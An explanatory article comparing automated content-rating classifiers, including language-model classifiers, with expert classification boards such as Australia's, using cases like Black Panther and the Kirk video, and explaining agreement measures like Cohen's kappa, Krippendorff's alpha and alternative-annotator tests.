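# Automated AI content classifiers compared with expert classification boards

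## What classification boards and automated classifiers do

A classification board is a standing body of people that applies written standards to films, games, publications or online posts and issues ratings, restrictions or bans. The oldest boards began as censors. Britain's film board dates from 1912 and Australia's from 1917, when it was called the Commonwealth Film Censorship Board. Bans are now a small part of the work. The Australian board rated 396 cinema films in the year to June 2025 and banned none (Australian Classification Board, *Classification Board and Classification Review Board Annual Reports 2024–25*, 2025). The board mostly advises people, especially parents, about what a title contains and what age it suits.

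Software now does much of this work too. Game shops and streaming services use it to generate official age ratings, social media companies use it to find posts that break their rules, and AI companies use it to screen people's messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Whether it can replace a board depends on what a board does, which is easiest to see in a single case.

### How one film gets its rating

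Walt Disney Studios Motion Pictures applied to the Australian Classification Board on 31 January 2018 for a rating for *Black Panther*, a 134-minute superhero film. On 5 February the board rated the film M, with the advice "Action violence". The board's *Decision Report* gives its reasoning.

Board members watch what the applicant submits and take handwritten notes to use when they discuss the rating. They look for six elements: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. "Themes", the loosest of these, covers subject matter such as revenge or suicide. Members judge the impact of each element, meaning the strength of its effect on a viewer, and the guidelines set a maximum impact for each rating.

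| Rating | Highest impact allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| G | very mild | suitable for a general audience |
| PG | mild | parental guidance recommended for under-15s |
| M | moderate | not recommended for under-15s, but no legal restriction |
| MA 15+ | strong | under-15s need a parent or guardian with them |
| R 18+ | high | adults only |

Beyond these there are X 18+, for films of real sexual activity between consenting adults, and Refused Classification, which amounts to a ban.

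In *Black Panther* the panel found that themes and violence mattered, and considered them together because the plot is a story of revenge. The report cites three scenes. At 24 minutes two men duel at a waterfall and one takes a spear point in the shoulder, which leaves a small bloody wound. At 103 minutes a warrior has her throat cut in a mass battle, but the film shows no blood or wound. At 115 minutes the hero drives a spear into the villain's chest, again without visible blood. The panel reasoned that superhero action with so little injury detail did not exceed a moderate impact, so it rated the film M. It also noted some bad language, which did not affect the rating because it would have fitted a lower one. A senior panellist then confirmed that the report reflected the decision and any minority opinions, though it records none.

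The element with the highest impact determines the rating, and the consumer advice (the short phrase printed beside the rating) normally names that element. The advice usually matches the wording of the impact scale too, but not always. The board rated the horror film *Terrifier 3* R 18+ for its high impact, but the consumer advice read "Strong horror violence".

Board members consider context when they judge impact. Under the guidelines, they look at whether the story justifies the material and at its detail, tone and treatment, so a scene that fits M in one film may not fit it in another. *Mickey 17* is about a man whose employers use him up in experiments and reprint him each time he dies, but the board gave it an M because it found the handling light and comic. *Sinners* has three sex scenes without nudity. The board decided that, together with the sexual talk, their cumulative impact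 was just above what M allows, so the sexual content alone would have required MA 15+. In *Anora*, the board counted more than 434 uses of strong language in 139 minutes, or about three a minute. A program could do that count, but it is much less obvious how it should judge whether three sex scenes add up to slightly more than the "moderate" impact allowed at M, since the scale has no units.

The statute also requires members to weigh the standards that reasonable adults generally accept, the work's artistic or educational merit, its general character and its likely audience.

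### The main boards

Australia's Classification Board is an independent statutory body whose membership must by law broadly represent the community. A separate Review Board meets when someone applies for a review. It makes a fresh decision by majority, according to Australian Classification's *Classification Review Board*.

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films, discs and streaming titles under guidelines that it revises every four or five years, most recently after consulting 12,000 people, according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you*. According to the BBFC's *What is classification*, at least two Compliance Officers usually watch a cinema film and managers approve most of their recommendations, while one officer is normally enough for a disc or a streaming title. Borderline cases can go up as far as the chief executive, the president and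 the vice-presidents.

The US film industry runs its own board, the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), as a voluntary alternative to government censorship. According to CARA's *Resources & FAQS*, a panel of parents watches the whole film, and each member votes individually and gives reasons. The panel then discusses the film and sets the rating and its descriptor by simple majority. NBC Los Angeles reported that at least five members must have seen the film and that CARA prefers an odd number to avoid ties.

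New Zealand's Classification Office, led by the Chief Censor, has stronger powers than most classification boards. It can rule a publication "objectionable", which makes even possessing it a crime. It did so in 2019 with the gunman's video of the Christchurch mosque attacks.

Meta created the Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, and the board began taking cases in 2020. Unlike the other boards, it does not rate anything by age. It selects a small number of cases from a very large number of appeals. Meta must follow its ruling on a particular post but not its wider recommendations.

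The expertise of film board members consists of practice in applying one written standard, plus some claim to represent the public whose standard it is. Australia's members include a fine-art valuer, a former cinema manager and a woman who used to train customs officers. Steven Thomson, the board's director, told ScreenHub's *Inside the Australian Classification Board* that members need no particular background in games or cinema and are trained in classification after they join. CARA goes further and stresses that its raters are not industry experts. They must be parents, and their job is to predict the rating that most American parents would choose. Software can perhaps acquire the same practice, but it would be harder for it to claim to represent the public.

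### Three kinds of automation

The oldest kind of automated classifier in official use is the rating tool. A game developer fills in the questionnaire of the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which several national rating authorities share, and fixed rules turn the answers into a rating for each territory. Tools for film and television may instead use tags that somebody has attached to scenes. The software need not examine the game or film itself, so the rating is only as good as the answers or tags. An artificial intelligence may also supply the answers, since the definition of a tool in Australian Classification's *Industry classifications* allows one to classify content through the tool. Boards check a small share of the ratings, mostly those that already look doubtful, and change many of the ones they check.

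Some standards work well as fixed rules. Since September 2024, any game in Australia with paid loot boxes (purchases whose contents depend on chance) must be rated at least M, and any game with simulated gambling must be rated R 18+. The board has no discretion over either rule. It rated an American college football game M because of its chance-based purchases, and a pirate adventure with blackjack and poker tables R 18+, although the player never bets real money. An automated tool needs only one more line of logic to apply such a rule, and a change to the rule takes effect across the whole market at once. The IARC tool's R 18+ ratings rose from 1,944 in 2023–24 to 7,501 the year after, very probably because of the gambling rule. A standard such as "justified by context" is harder to turn into a fixed rule, because someone has to break it down into questions that a developer can answer.

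A second kind of software learns from labelled examples. People sort thousands of images or comments into categories such as "nudity" and "no nudity", and training adjusts a statistical model until it reproduces their labels reasonably well. The model then gives each new item a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which some action follows. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden material but also flags more permitted material. Unlike a rating tool, this software examines the content, but it never consults a written standard. It learns only from how the labellers applied the standard, so an operator who changes the rules must usually collect new labels and train the model again.

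With a language-model classifier, the operator gives a large language model the text of the policy and the item to be classified, and the model returns a label, often with an explanation. The operator changes the policy by editing the text. Of the three kinds of classifier, this one looks most like a board, since both involve guidelines, a piece of content and a set of reasons. That likeness is why the comparison with boards is now a serious one, though evidence is needed to show how similar the two processes are.

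In practice, people combine software with human judgement. In 2025 the BBFC built an AI tool that flags violence, nudity, language and other issues in HBO Max's catalogue, while its officers kept sole responsibility for the ratings. The whole catalogue took six months with the tool, against an estimated 1,570 officer working days without it. These figures don't show how much work the tool saved, because the BBFC's announcement doesn't give the number of officer days worked with it, and a dozen or so officers could complete 1,570 working days in six months without any software.

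### The difference in volume

Classification software is useful because it can rate far more content than a board can. In Australia, the IARC tool issued 394,619 game ratings in 2024–25, about 3,300 for each of the 119 issued by the Australian Classification Board. The board made 829 decisions in total, including changes of title and assessments for advertising. Three other tools, belonging to Netflix, Amazon and the ratings company Spherex, added 7,254 film and television ratings, and industry employees with government accreditation added 2,958.

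The board could not plausibly expand enough to close that gap. It had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members that year, plus some temporary help. The Australian Classification Board's *Modernising Australia’s Classification Scheme* (2024) states that each member views up to 300 minutes of material a day and writes a report to justify each decision.

Counting titles overstates the software's role, though. Distributors still take most of their biggest releases to the board, which rated over four fifths of the 20 highest-earning films in Australian cinemas in 2025, according to figures in the Australian Classification Board's *Classification Board submission on Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards (2026)* (2026). They also bring it borderline cases in which accredited classifiers do not feel comfortable choosing between two ratings, according to the Australian Classification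 Board's *Classification Board submission on Cost Recovery Implementation Statement for Classification Services (2025)* (2025). The board therefore classifies far fewer titles than the tools do, and its titles are probably harder to classify, so an error rate measured on one group may not hold for the other.

### Age rating, platform moderation and AI safety screening

In October 2025 Meta announced that PG-13, CARA's label for films that may be unsuitable for children under 13, would guide what teenagers see on Instagram. *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that the Motion Picture Association, which owns the trademark, demanded that Meta dissociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools from the film ratings. The two sides settled in March 2026. In *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (Motion Picture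 Association, 2026), the association's chairman said the systems "operate in very different contexts". The chairman is right, though the association also had a brand to protect. *How Instagram’s ‘PG-13’ Branding for Teens Unraveled* (Finnegan, 2026) quotes its lawyer's argument that dissatisfaction with Meta's automated classification would rub off on the film ratings.

A classification board gives an age rating to a finished work, which a known applicant submits, usually before release. The board has days to place the work on a graded scale. Platforms moderate enormous numbers of posts written by strangers, and mostly choose whether to leave a post up, remove it, label it or show it to fewer people. Much of the relevant context is outside the post, including who wrote it, to whom, and during what events. Some users also disguise what they write to get past the filter, which film distributors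 have little opportunity to do.

Software that screens an AI system's inputs and outputs has to decide, often within a fraction of a second, whether a request or a half-written answer would help somebody do harm, and then block it, let it through or pass it on for closer inspection. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a poison. There is no published work to rate, and no public board has decades of decisions on such exchanges that the software could be checked against.

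A fair comparison therefore gives the classifier and the board the same task. A rating tool can fairly be compared with the board whose guidelines it encodes, on the same titles. Australian law encourages this comparison by making broad consistency with board decisions a condition of a tool's approval. A language model can fairly be tested on a post that the Oversight Board has decided, using the same policy and background, though the Oversight Board selects difficult cases. Success at catching dangerous chatbot requests is poor evidence about film ratings. The classifier and the board also need to see the same material. A model that reads only the subtitles of *Black Panther* cannot detect the absence of blood, which was decisive for the M rating. Boards don't always review a whole work either. Thomson told ScreenHub that applicants typically send a 30-minute reel of a game's strongest content,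 so the panel also depends partly on what the applicant chose to show.

Where the comparison is fair, one can measure how often the software agrees with the board and how often board members agree with one another. Nobody can reasonably expect the software to agree with the board more often than its members agree among themselves. Agreement doesn't show whether similar cases are treated alike. Even if every label were correct, one would still need to ask whether the law allows a machine to decide, whether the explanation given for a label describes what actually produced it, and who can get a wrong decision changed. Whether people accept a system's decisions is also a separate question from whether it is entitled to make them.

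## How agreement and consistency are measured

The simplest way to compare a classifier with a board is to have both rate the same films and count how often they give the same rating. If they match on 90 films out of 100, their percent agreement is 90%. This measure is easy to understand, but some of the matches may be due to chance. It also counts all mismatches equally, whether a film is rated PG instead of M or G instead of R 18+.

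### Kappa, weighted kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if the board and the classifier each assigned ratings at random but in their usual proportions. It is calculated by multiplying the share of films that the board gave each rating by the share that the classifier gave the same rating, then adding the products. If both rate half of all films PG and half M, they will match half the time by chance, so Pe is 0.5. If they actually match 90% of the time, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which means they have achieved 80% of the possible improvement over chance.

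Kappa also equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Weighted kappa uses this form for ordered ratings and weights each disagreement by its distance on the scale. With linear weights, a disagreement between PG and R 18+, which are three steps apart, counts three times as much as one between PG and M. With quadratic weights, it counts nine times as much. The formula doesn't determine which weights are right, so anyone who publishes a weighted kappa needs to state them.

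Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, but it estimates chance disagreement from all raters' pooled ratings. It works with any number of raters, with ordered or unordered categories, and with cases that some raters never saw, which is useful when different board members rate different films. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents it as a measure of how far one can trust the resulting data to represent anything worth analysing.

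### When nearly everything is harmless

Luck matters most when one answer dominates, as it does in platform moderation. Suppose a board and a classifier each check 1,000 posts against one rule. Three different classifiers could all reach 95% agreement:

| Classifier | Both find a violation | Only the board does | Only the classifier does | Neither does | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
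| Flags nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95% | 0 |
| Flags 50 posts, half of them rightly | 25 | 25 | 25 | 925 | 95% | 0.47 |
| Flags 500 posts, on a rule that 500 posts break | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% | 0.90 |

The board finds nothing wrong with 95% of the posts, so a classifier that flags nothing agrees with the board 95% of the time but is useless, because it misses every post the board would flag.

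The gap between agreement and kappa can be large on less extreme data too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every model. The best model agreed with the reference labels 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51.

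Some statisticians think kappa overcorrects for chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that kappa's correction assumes raters always guess. Two experts may call nearly everything harmless because they correctly see that it is, but kappa counts that agreement as chance. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who checked a set of annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, yet their kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly all of the annotations correct. The paper therefore treats an adjusted kappa of 0.853 as the better measure.

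That preference seems mistaken. With two possible labels, the adjusted figure is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it restates the raw number on another scale, and the classifier that flags nothing would score 0.90 on it. The low kappa also reflects a real disagreement, because the experts agreed that most annotations were fine but rarely agreed on which ones were wrong. If they marked items wrong at similar rates, the published figures imply that each did so for about 4% of items, and that when one expert marked an item wrong, another agreed only about one time in ten. A board that looks for rare violations needs its members to agree on what those violations are.

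Fixed minimums for kappa don't help much either, because the same error rates produce different kappas as violations become rarer. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of violations caught and the share of harmless items left alone. On that measure, the classifier that flags nothing scores 50% and the one that finds half the violations scores about 74%. Publishing the two shares separately is better still, because missed violations and false alarms harm different people. Calculating either share, however, requires treating the board's answers as correct.

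### A worked example

Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) lists 127 titles that its staff picked at random from 473 decisions by Netflix's rating tool, with the tool's rating and the board's rating for each. Counting the pairs gives this table:

| Tool's rating | Board: G | Board: PG | Board: M | Board: MA 15+ | Board: R 18+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
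| G | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| PG | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| M | 0 | 3 | 49 | 4 | 0 | 56 |
| MA 15+ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 31 |
| R 18+ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 34 | 50 | 35 | 0 | 127 |

The matches lie on the diagonal: 8 + 30 + 49 + 30 = 117, so agreement is 117/127, or 92.1%. Chance agreement comes from the totals:

Pe = (9×8 + 30×34 + 56×50 + 31×35 + 1×0) / 127² = 4,977 / 16,129 = 0.309

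Kappa is therefore (0.921 − 0.309) / (1 − 0.309), or 0.886. Alpha is also 0.886 when the ratings are treated as unordered.

All ten disagreements are one step wide, so the average distance between the two ratings is 10/127, or 0.079 steps. Random assignment with the same totals would give an average distance of 0.956 steps. Linear weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of those distances, or 0.918, and quadratic weights raise it to 0.950. Kappa for the same 127 pairs can therefore accurately be reported as 0.89, 0.92 or 0.95, depending on the weighting.

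A different random sample would have given a slightly different result. The 95% confidence interval for agreement is about 86% to 96%, calculated by Wilson's method, which works well for percentages near 100. An approximate interval for kappa is 0.82 to 0.95. These intervals describe the tool's performance over a long run of similar titles. For the 473 decisions alone, the interval for agreement is a little narrower, about 87% to 95%, because the staff had checked more than a quarter of them. Neither interval is useful for judging the tool's performance on adults-only films, since the board rated none of the 127 titles R 18+.

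### How a board's own errors limit the score

If a classifier agrees with the board in 92% of cases, its error rate is 8% only if the board never errs. Suppose that every case has a correct answer under the written standard, that only two answers are possible, and that each of two panels gives the correct one 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one panel doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both panels are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and since there is only one wrong answer, they agree in those cases too. The panels therefore agree in 82% of cases.

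A classifier that follows the standard 95% of the time, again with independent errors, would agree with a panel 86% of the time. Both are right in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. The classifier makes half as many mistakes as the panel, yet judged against the panel it appears to be wrong in about one case in seven. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would agree with the panel only 90% of the time. With more than two possible ratings, agreement between two deciders that both make mistakes drops slightly, because they may be wrong in different ways.

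In this example the classifier agrees with each panel more often than the panels agree with each other, so agreement between panels is a benchmark, not a strict upper limit. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a real case in which models scored 67% on a task where people scored 57%. When experts' labels are so uncertain that any person or model has an expected accuracy of 60%, the paper calculates that the chance of scoring above 80% on 100 cases is close to zero. Accuracy scores may then not distinguish an expert from a novice.

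Independence is the weakest assumption here. Panels of one board share guidelines and training, and a case that is hard for one panel is probably hard for another. Without independence, the rate of agreement between any two deciders is

1 − a − b + 2s

where a and b are their error rates and s is the share of cases in which both are wrong. For the two panels this comes to 80% plus twice the shared errors. If half of each panel's errors are shared, s is 5% and the panels agree 90% of the time. The classifier, if its own errors are still independent of theirs, stays at 86%. It now looks worse than a second panel, although it is more accurate than either.

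Shared errors can also inflate a classifier's agreement score. A classifier trained on the board's past decisions may have learned the board's mistakes along with its standard. If the classifier and the board are both right in 90% of cases and make the same errors in the rest, the classifier scores 100%, while one that made no errors would score 90%. Agreement therefore measures how well the software imitates the board. Testing whether it follows the standard would require deciding a sample of cases by a better method, perhaps with a larger panel and more time, though even a larger panel may share the board's habits.

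### Comparing the classifier with a second panel

Agreement with the board is worth measuring because distributors want to know whether the classifier would rate their film as the board would have. The fair way to measure it is to compare the classifier with a second human panel. Panel A, panel B and the classifier separately rate the same random sample of films. If the classifier matches panel A at least as often as panel B does, replacing panel A with the classifier would change no more ratings than replacing it with panel B.

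*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) turns this comparison into a number called rater equivalence, the size of the smallest human panel that scores as well as the classifier. In one of its examples the classifier is worth 1.96 raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a procedure that instead ends in a yes or no:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the language model labels it as well.
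2. Set one person aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the model's label, and what share gave the absent person's label.
3. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the absent person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. A tie earns both of them a point. Each one's points divided by the number of items is their "advantage probability".
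4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's probability is higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. Repeat with each person set aside in turn, and tighten the significance threshold to allow for running several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three board members rate a film M, M and MA 15+, and the model rates it M. If the member who chose MA 15+ is left out, the model matches both remaining members and the left-out member matches neither, so only the model gets a point. If one of the members who chose M is left out, the model and that member each match one of the two remaining members, so both get a point.

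The result depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers, reasoning that experts cost more. In their data, nearly every model passed when ε exceeded 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Saving money is a reasonable motive for a researcher with thousands of items to label, but it is harder to defend when the label restricts who may see a film. Calderon and colleagues set ε to zero when testing the separate question of whether a model outperforms people, and a regulator could reasonably require the same.

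The rarity problem arises here too, because of ties. In one of the ten datasets, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always gave the top score would pass. Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that rare labels count as much as the common one. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a language model agreed with the experts 95.7% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other (92.6%). But by the same rough arithmetic as before, somebody who marked every item "correct" without reading it would have agreed with the experts about 96% of the time.

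The 2025 procedure also needs the same people to label every item, or at least a large common set, and boards don't always work that way. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the all-human panel. It repeats this on hundreds of resampled versions of the data. By default, the model passes if the results indicate, at the 5% significance level, that the swap raises disagreement by less than a tenth.

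The researchers ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. With each model's best prompt, 95 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets, but no model passed on the hate speech dataset. The test seems to work. On a set of images with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, a model can pass and still disagree with part of the public. Four models passed on a set of chatbot safety judgements, but three of them failed when the researchers repeated the test with only Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues also note that the test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the people it replaces.

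### Bias, noise and the cost of errors

Bias is error shared by all of a classifier's or board's judgements, and noise is scatter between judgements that should be the same. Suppose one classifier rates ten very similar films PG, and another rates five of them PG and five MA 15+, when all ten should be rated M. Both are wrong by one step every time, so both have zero agreement with the correct ratings. The first classifier's error is pure bias, because it treats similar films alike but is too lenient with all of them. The second's is pure noise. Its ratings are right on average, but that doesn't help a distributor whose film was rated too strictly.

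For ratings placed on a numerical scale the two add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Both classifiers in the example have a mean squared error of 1, but one's error comes entirely from bias and the other's entirely from noise. An operator can correct a steady bias by moving a threshold, and can reduce noise by making the rules clearer or averaging several judgements. Software that applies fixed rules adds no noise, since the same answers always produce the same rating, but the people who supply the answers may add some. Given the same answers, two copies of such software have a kappa of 1 with each other even if their ratings are wrong.

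The Netflix figures show why an average can mislead. The tool rated five titles higher than the board did and five lower, so its average error relative to the board is zero. But in seven of those ten disagreements, the tool chose M when the board chose PG or MA 15+. The tool may tend towards the middle of the scale, although seven cases are too few to be confident.

Four of the seven also cross the threshold at which Australian ratings become legally binding. The board put 35 titles in MA 15+, and the tool would have left four of them (11%) open to unaccompanied children under 15. It restricted only one of the 92 titles that the board left unrestricted. With so few cases, the true share of missed restrictions could be from about 5% to 26%, which is much less reassuring than 92% agreement.

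Neither percent agreement nor the usual forms of kappa distinguish a rating that is too low from one that is too high. A rating that is too low exposes children to material their parents would have kept from them, while one that is too high shrinks the distributor's audience and leads parents to ignore warnings. In Australian Classification's pilot, a rating one step too high could pass if the case was borderline, but a rating that was too low always failed because it gave viewers too little protection.

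If under-rating a film is four times as serious as over-rating it, the tool's five low and five high ratings carry a total penalty of 5×4 + 5×1 = 25. A tool with one low and nine high ratings would have the same percent agreement but a penalty of only 13. Under the same weighting, a classifier that is unsure between M and MA 15+ should choose MA 15+ whenever the probability that MA 15+ is correct exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

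Using the same ratio at every point on the scale would be a poor choice. Errors between G and PG matter little in either direction. Over-rating an R 18+ film means banning it, so a classifier should recommend a ban only when it puts the probability that one is warranted far above 20%.

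## How often expert boards disagree

On 11 September 2025 the Australian Classification Board banned a 19-second video of the fatal shooting of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. The Classification Review Board met in October and reviewed the same video under the same guidelines, but on 5 December it rated the video R 18+, which makes it legal for adults. One of the Review Board's three members would have kept the ban. A program that banned the video would have agreed with the official decision only until 5 December.

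Disputes like this one are easy to find because boards publish them. A fair test of software requires knowing how often two panels would disagree about an ordinary comedy or war film, which is much harder to find out.

### Three killings and a mass shooting

The Kirk video reached the board through the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online content regulator. eSafety received complaints in September 2025 about footage of recent killings in the United States. Once the board banned the footage, eSafety could order platforms to remove it. X Corp, which owns the social network X, applied for a review of three of the bans.

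The guidelines ban "gratuitous, exploitative or offensive" depictions of real violence that are very detailed or have a high impact. The reasons in the Classification Review Board's *Review of Classification Board’s decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05224 (19”)* (2025) show that both sides accepted that the violence was real and its impact high. They disagreed about whether the video was gratuitous, exploitative or offensive enough to ban, and they drew opposite conclusions from almost every feature of it:

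| Feature | Majority (R 18+) | Minority (ban) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning card at the start | does not increase the impact | arouses curiosity and keeps people watching |
| Gentle song over the footage | does not increase the impact | makes the violence worse by contrast |
| Editing | apparently one unedited shot | raw footage made into a shareable video, probably for likes and views |
| Children on the platform | no reason for a ban, or R 18+ would be meaningless | part of the case for a ban |
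| Public value | a record of an event that people were debating | one of dozens of such videos, adding nothing new |

Both sides had seen everything on the screen, so a model that detected blood perfectly would not have settled their disagreement.

Also on 5 December, the Review Board lifted the bans on a five-second video of the Kirk shooting and a 28-second video of the killing of Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee. A minority again wanted to keep both bans.

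Nine days later, a mass shooting took place at a Chanukah event at Bondi, in Sydney. Somebody walked among the victims and filmed them for 73 seconds. The Classification Board banned the video in February 2026. X Corp applied for another review, arguing that the December decisions should settle the matter, but the Review Board upheld the ban by two votes to one on 25 May.

In the Classification Review Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2026), the majority accepted that consistency has value but gave earlier decisions little weight, because each film's content and context are different. It also argued that the cases differed, because the December videos showed attacks that happened abroad, while the Bondi footage showed the aftermath and was much more detailed. Those differences are real, and the ban is easy to defend because the camera lingers on the faces of unresponsive people.

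The reasoning about editing, however, reversed between the two decisions. In December, the majority counted the lack of editing in the Kirk video's favour because nobody had stylised the violence. In May, the majority held that the lack of editing made the Bondi video more raw and intrusive, which raised its impact. A publisher could not tell from the two decisions whether leaving footage unedited counts for or against it.

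The board's membership had also changed. The six current members listed by Australian Classification all took office on 6 December 2025, the day after the Kirk decision, and only one of them, Damien Power, had served on the outgoing board. No one can say how much of the difference between the December and May decisions came from the footage and how much from the members. The May dissent closely follows the December majority opinion, even in the wording of some sentences.

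The eSafety Commissioner told the Review Board about another video with much the same Bondi footage, 12 seconds longer, which the Classification Board had banned in December. Comparing the two videos would have been a better test of consistency, but the Review Board had no access to the longer one and drew no conclusion from it. The Classification Board had banned both versions.

### What counts as a reward

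Some disagreements are mainly about what a rule means. In *Disciples: Liberation*, a fantasy strategy game, a player who chooses a sexual encounter reads a few lines describing it and then receives an "achievement", a virtual trophy. The Australian guidelines allow sexual activity related to incentives or rewards only at R 18+. According to the 2021–22 annual report of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board, most of the panel treated the trophy as a reward and rated the game R 18+. A minority argued that the trophy did not help the player progress and that it came from Steam, the platform that delivers the game, rather than from the game itself.

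A similar rule bans games that link illegal drug use to rewards. Between 2018 and 2022, the Review Board lifted bans that the Classification Board had imposed over drug use on *We Happy Few*, *Disco Elysium: The Final Cut* and *RimWorld*. The player's character in *Disco Elysium* is a functioning addict. According to the two boards' 2020–21 report, the reviewers decided "after much deliberation" that drugs do the character more harm than good, so the drug use is not a reward.

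The guidelines don't say whether a trophy counts, so two careful panels can apply the same rule to the same game and reach different ratings. The guideline writers could settle this by adding one sentence. The designer of a rating tool has to decide in advance whether a trophy counts, so the tool would give every such game the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### Sixteen reviews

The two Australian boards' annual reports for five of the years between 2018–19 and 2024–25 list 16 reviews:

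| Year | Rating lowered | Rating unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | *Rocketman* (MA 15+ to M), *Bumblebee* (M to PG), *We Happy Few* (ban to R 18+) | *Hellboy* |
| 2020–21 | *Ascendant* (MA 15+ to M), *Disco Elysium* (ban to R 18+), *The Suicide Squad* (R 18+ to MA 15+) | *Cuties*, *Spiral* |
| 2021–22 | *The Children in the Pictures* (MA 15+ to M), *Ghostbusters: Afterlife* (M to PG), *RimWorld* (ban to R 18+), *Good Luck to You, Leo Grande* (MA 15+ to M) | none |
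| 2023–24 | none | *The Kerala Story* |
| 2024–25 | none | *Gladiator II*, *Gender Queer* |

The Review Board lowered ten ratings by one step each, left six unchanged and raised none. Eight of the ten changes had legal effect because they lifted a ban or loosened an age restriction. Including the three December 2025 decisions and the Bondi decision, the total is 13 changes in 20 reviews.

Comparing only ratings would count two boards as agreeing even when they disagree about the consumer advice. The Classification Board and Classification Review Board's *Classification Board and Review Board Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) covers a single review, of the Indian film *The Kerala Story*. The reviewers kept the MA 15+ rating but rewrote the consumer advice to add a warning about "themes of religious intolerance", which parents may find more useful than the rating.

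The Classification Board and the Classification Review Board seem to have judged the same swearing differently in *Rocketman*, a film about the singer Elton John. According to their report for 2018–19, the Classification Board's advice was "Strong coarse language", which requires MA 15+. The Review Board rated the film M and listed "frequent coarse language" after themes, drug use and a sex scene.

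All ten reversals lowered the rating. Random scatter between panels would probably have raised some, so part of the explanation may be a steady difference, or bias, between the two boards. In 2021–22 the Review Board was unanimous in all four of its reversals. Three people tossing coins would all agree only one time in four, so they would be very unlikely to do so four times in a row. But the members discuss each film before they decide, which also produces agreement.

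Who applied for the reviews explains the reductions at least as much. Distributors and game makers brought 13 of the 16 reviews and won ten. Campaigners who objected to a work brought the other three, against *Cuties*, *The Kerala Story* and *Gender Queer*, and none changed the rating. Companies ask for lower ratings, so a record made up mostly of their applications will contain mostly reductions.

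The second review is also not independent of the first, because the reviewers read the original report and hear arguments from the applicant that the first panel may not have heard. Susan Bush, the Review Board's outgoing convenor, wrote in the 2024–25 annual report of the Australian Classification Board and the Review Board that the three drug-related bans came up for reconsideration after sustained public debate and engagement with the games industry. A reversal under those conditions reflects new arguments as well as differences between the two panels.

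### Why contested cases mislead

The share of reviewed ratings that are overturned can overstate how often boards disagree, because companies choose which ratings to have reviewed. A company pays a fee for a review, so it applies when it thinks the rating could be overturned and a lower one would make it more money. Suppose a board rates 800 films, of which 40 are borderline. A second panel would agree with the board on the other 760 and disagree on half of the borderline ones, so the two would disagree on 20 films, or 2.5%. If companies apply for reviews only in borderline cases, the reviewers will overturn half of the decisions they see, which is 20 times the rate of disagreement.

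Dividing reversals by all decisions makes the opposite mistake, because it treats every unchallenged decision as one that a second panel would have confirmed. The Classification Board rated 298 commercial games in 2021–22, and the Review Board overturned one of those decisions, about 0.3%. That figure also hides that the overturned decision, on *RimWorld*, was one of only two bans that year.

Majority voting increases agreement much more on easy cases than on hard ones. If 95% of a pool of qualified people would rate a film M and 5% would rate it MA 15+, two people drawn at random from the pool agree 90.5% of the time. Two panels of three, each deciding by majority without discussion, agree 98.6% of the time, because a single member with an unusual view is usually outvoted. If the pool splits 60 to 40 instead, two individuals agree 52% of the time and two panels only 54%.

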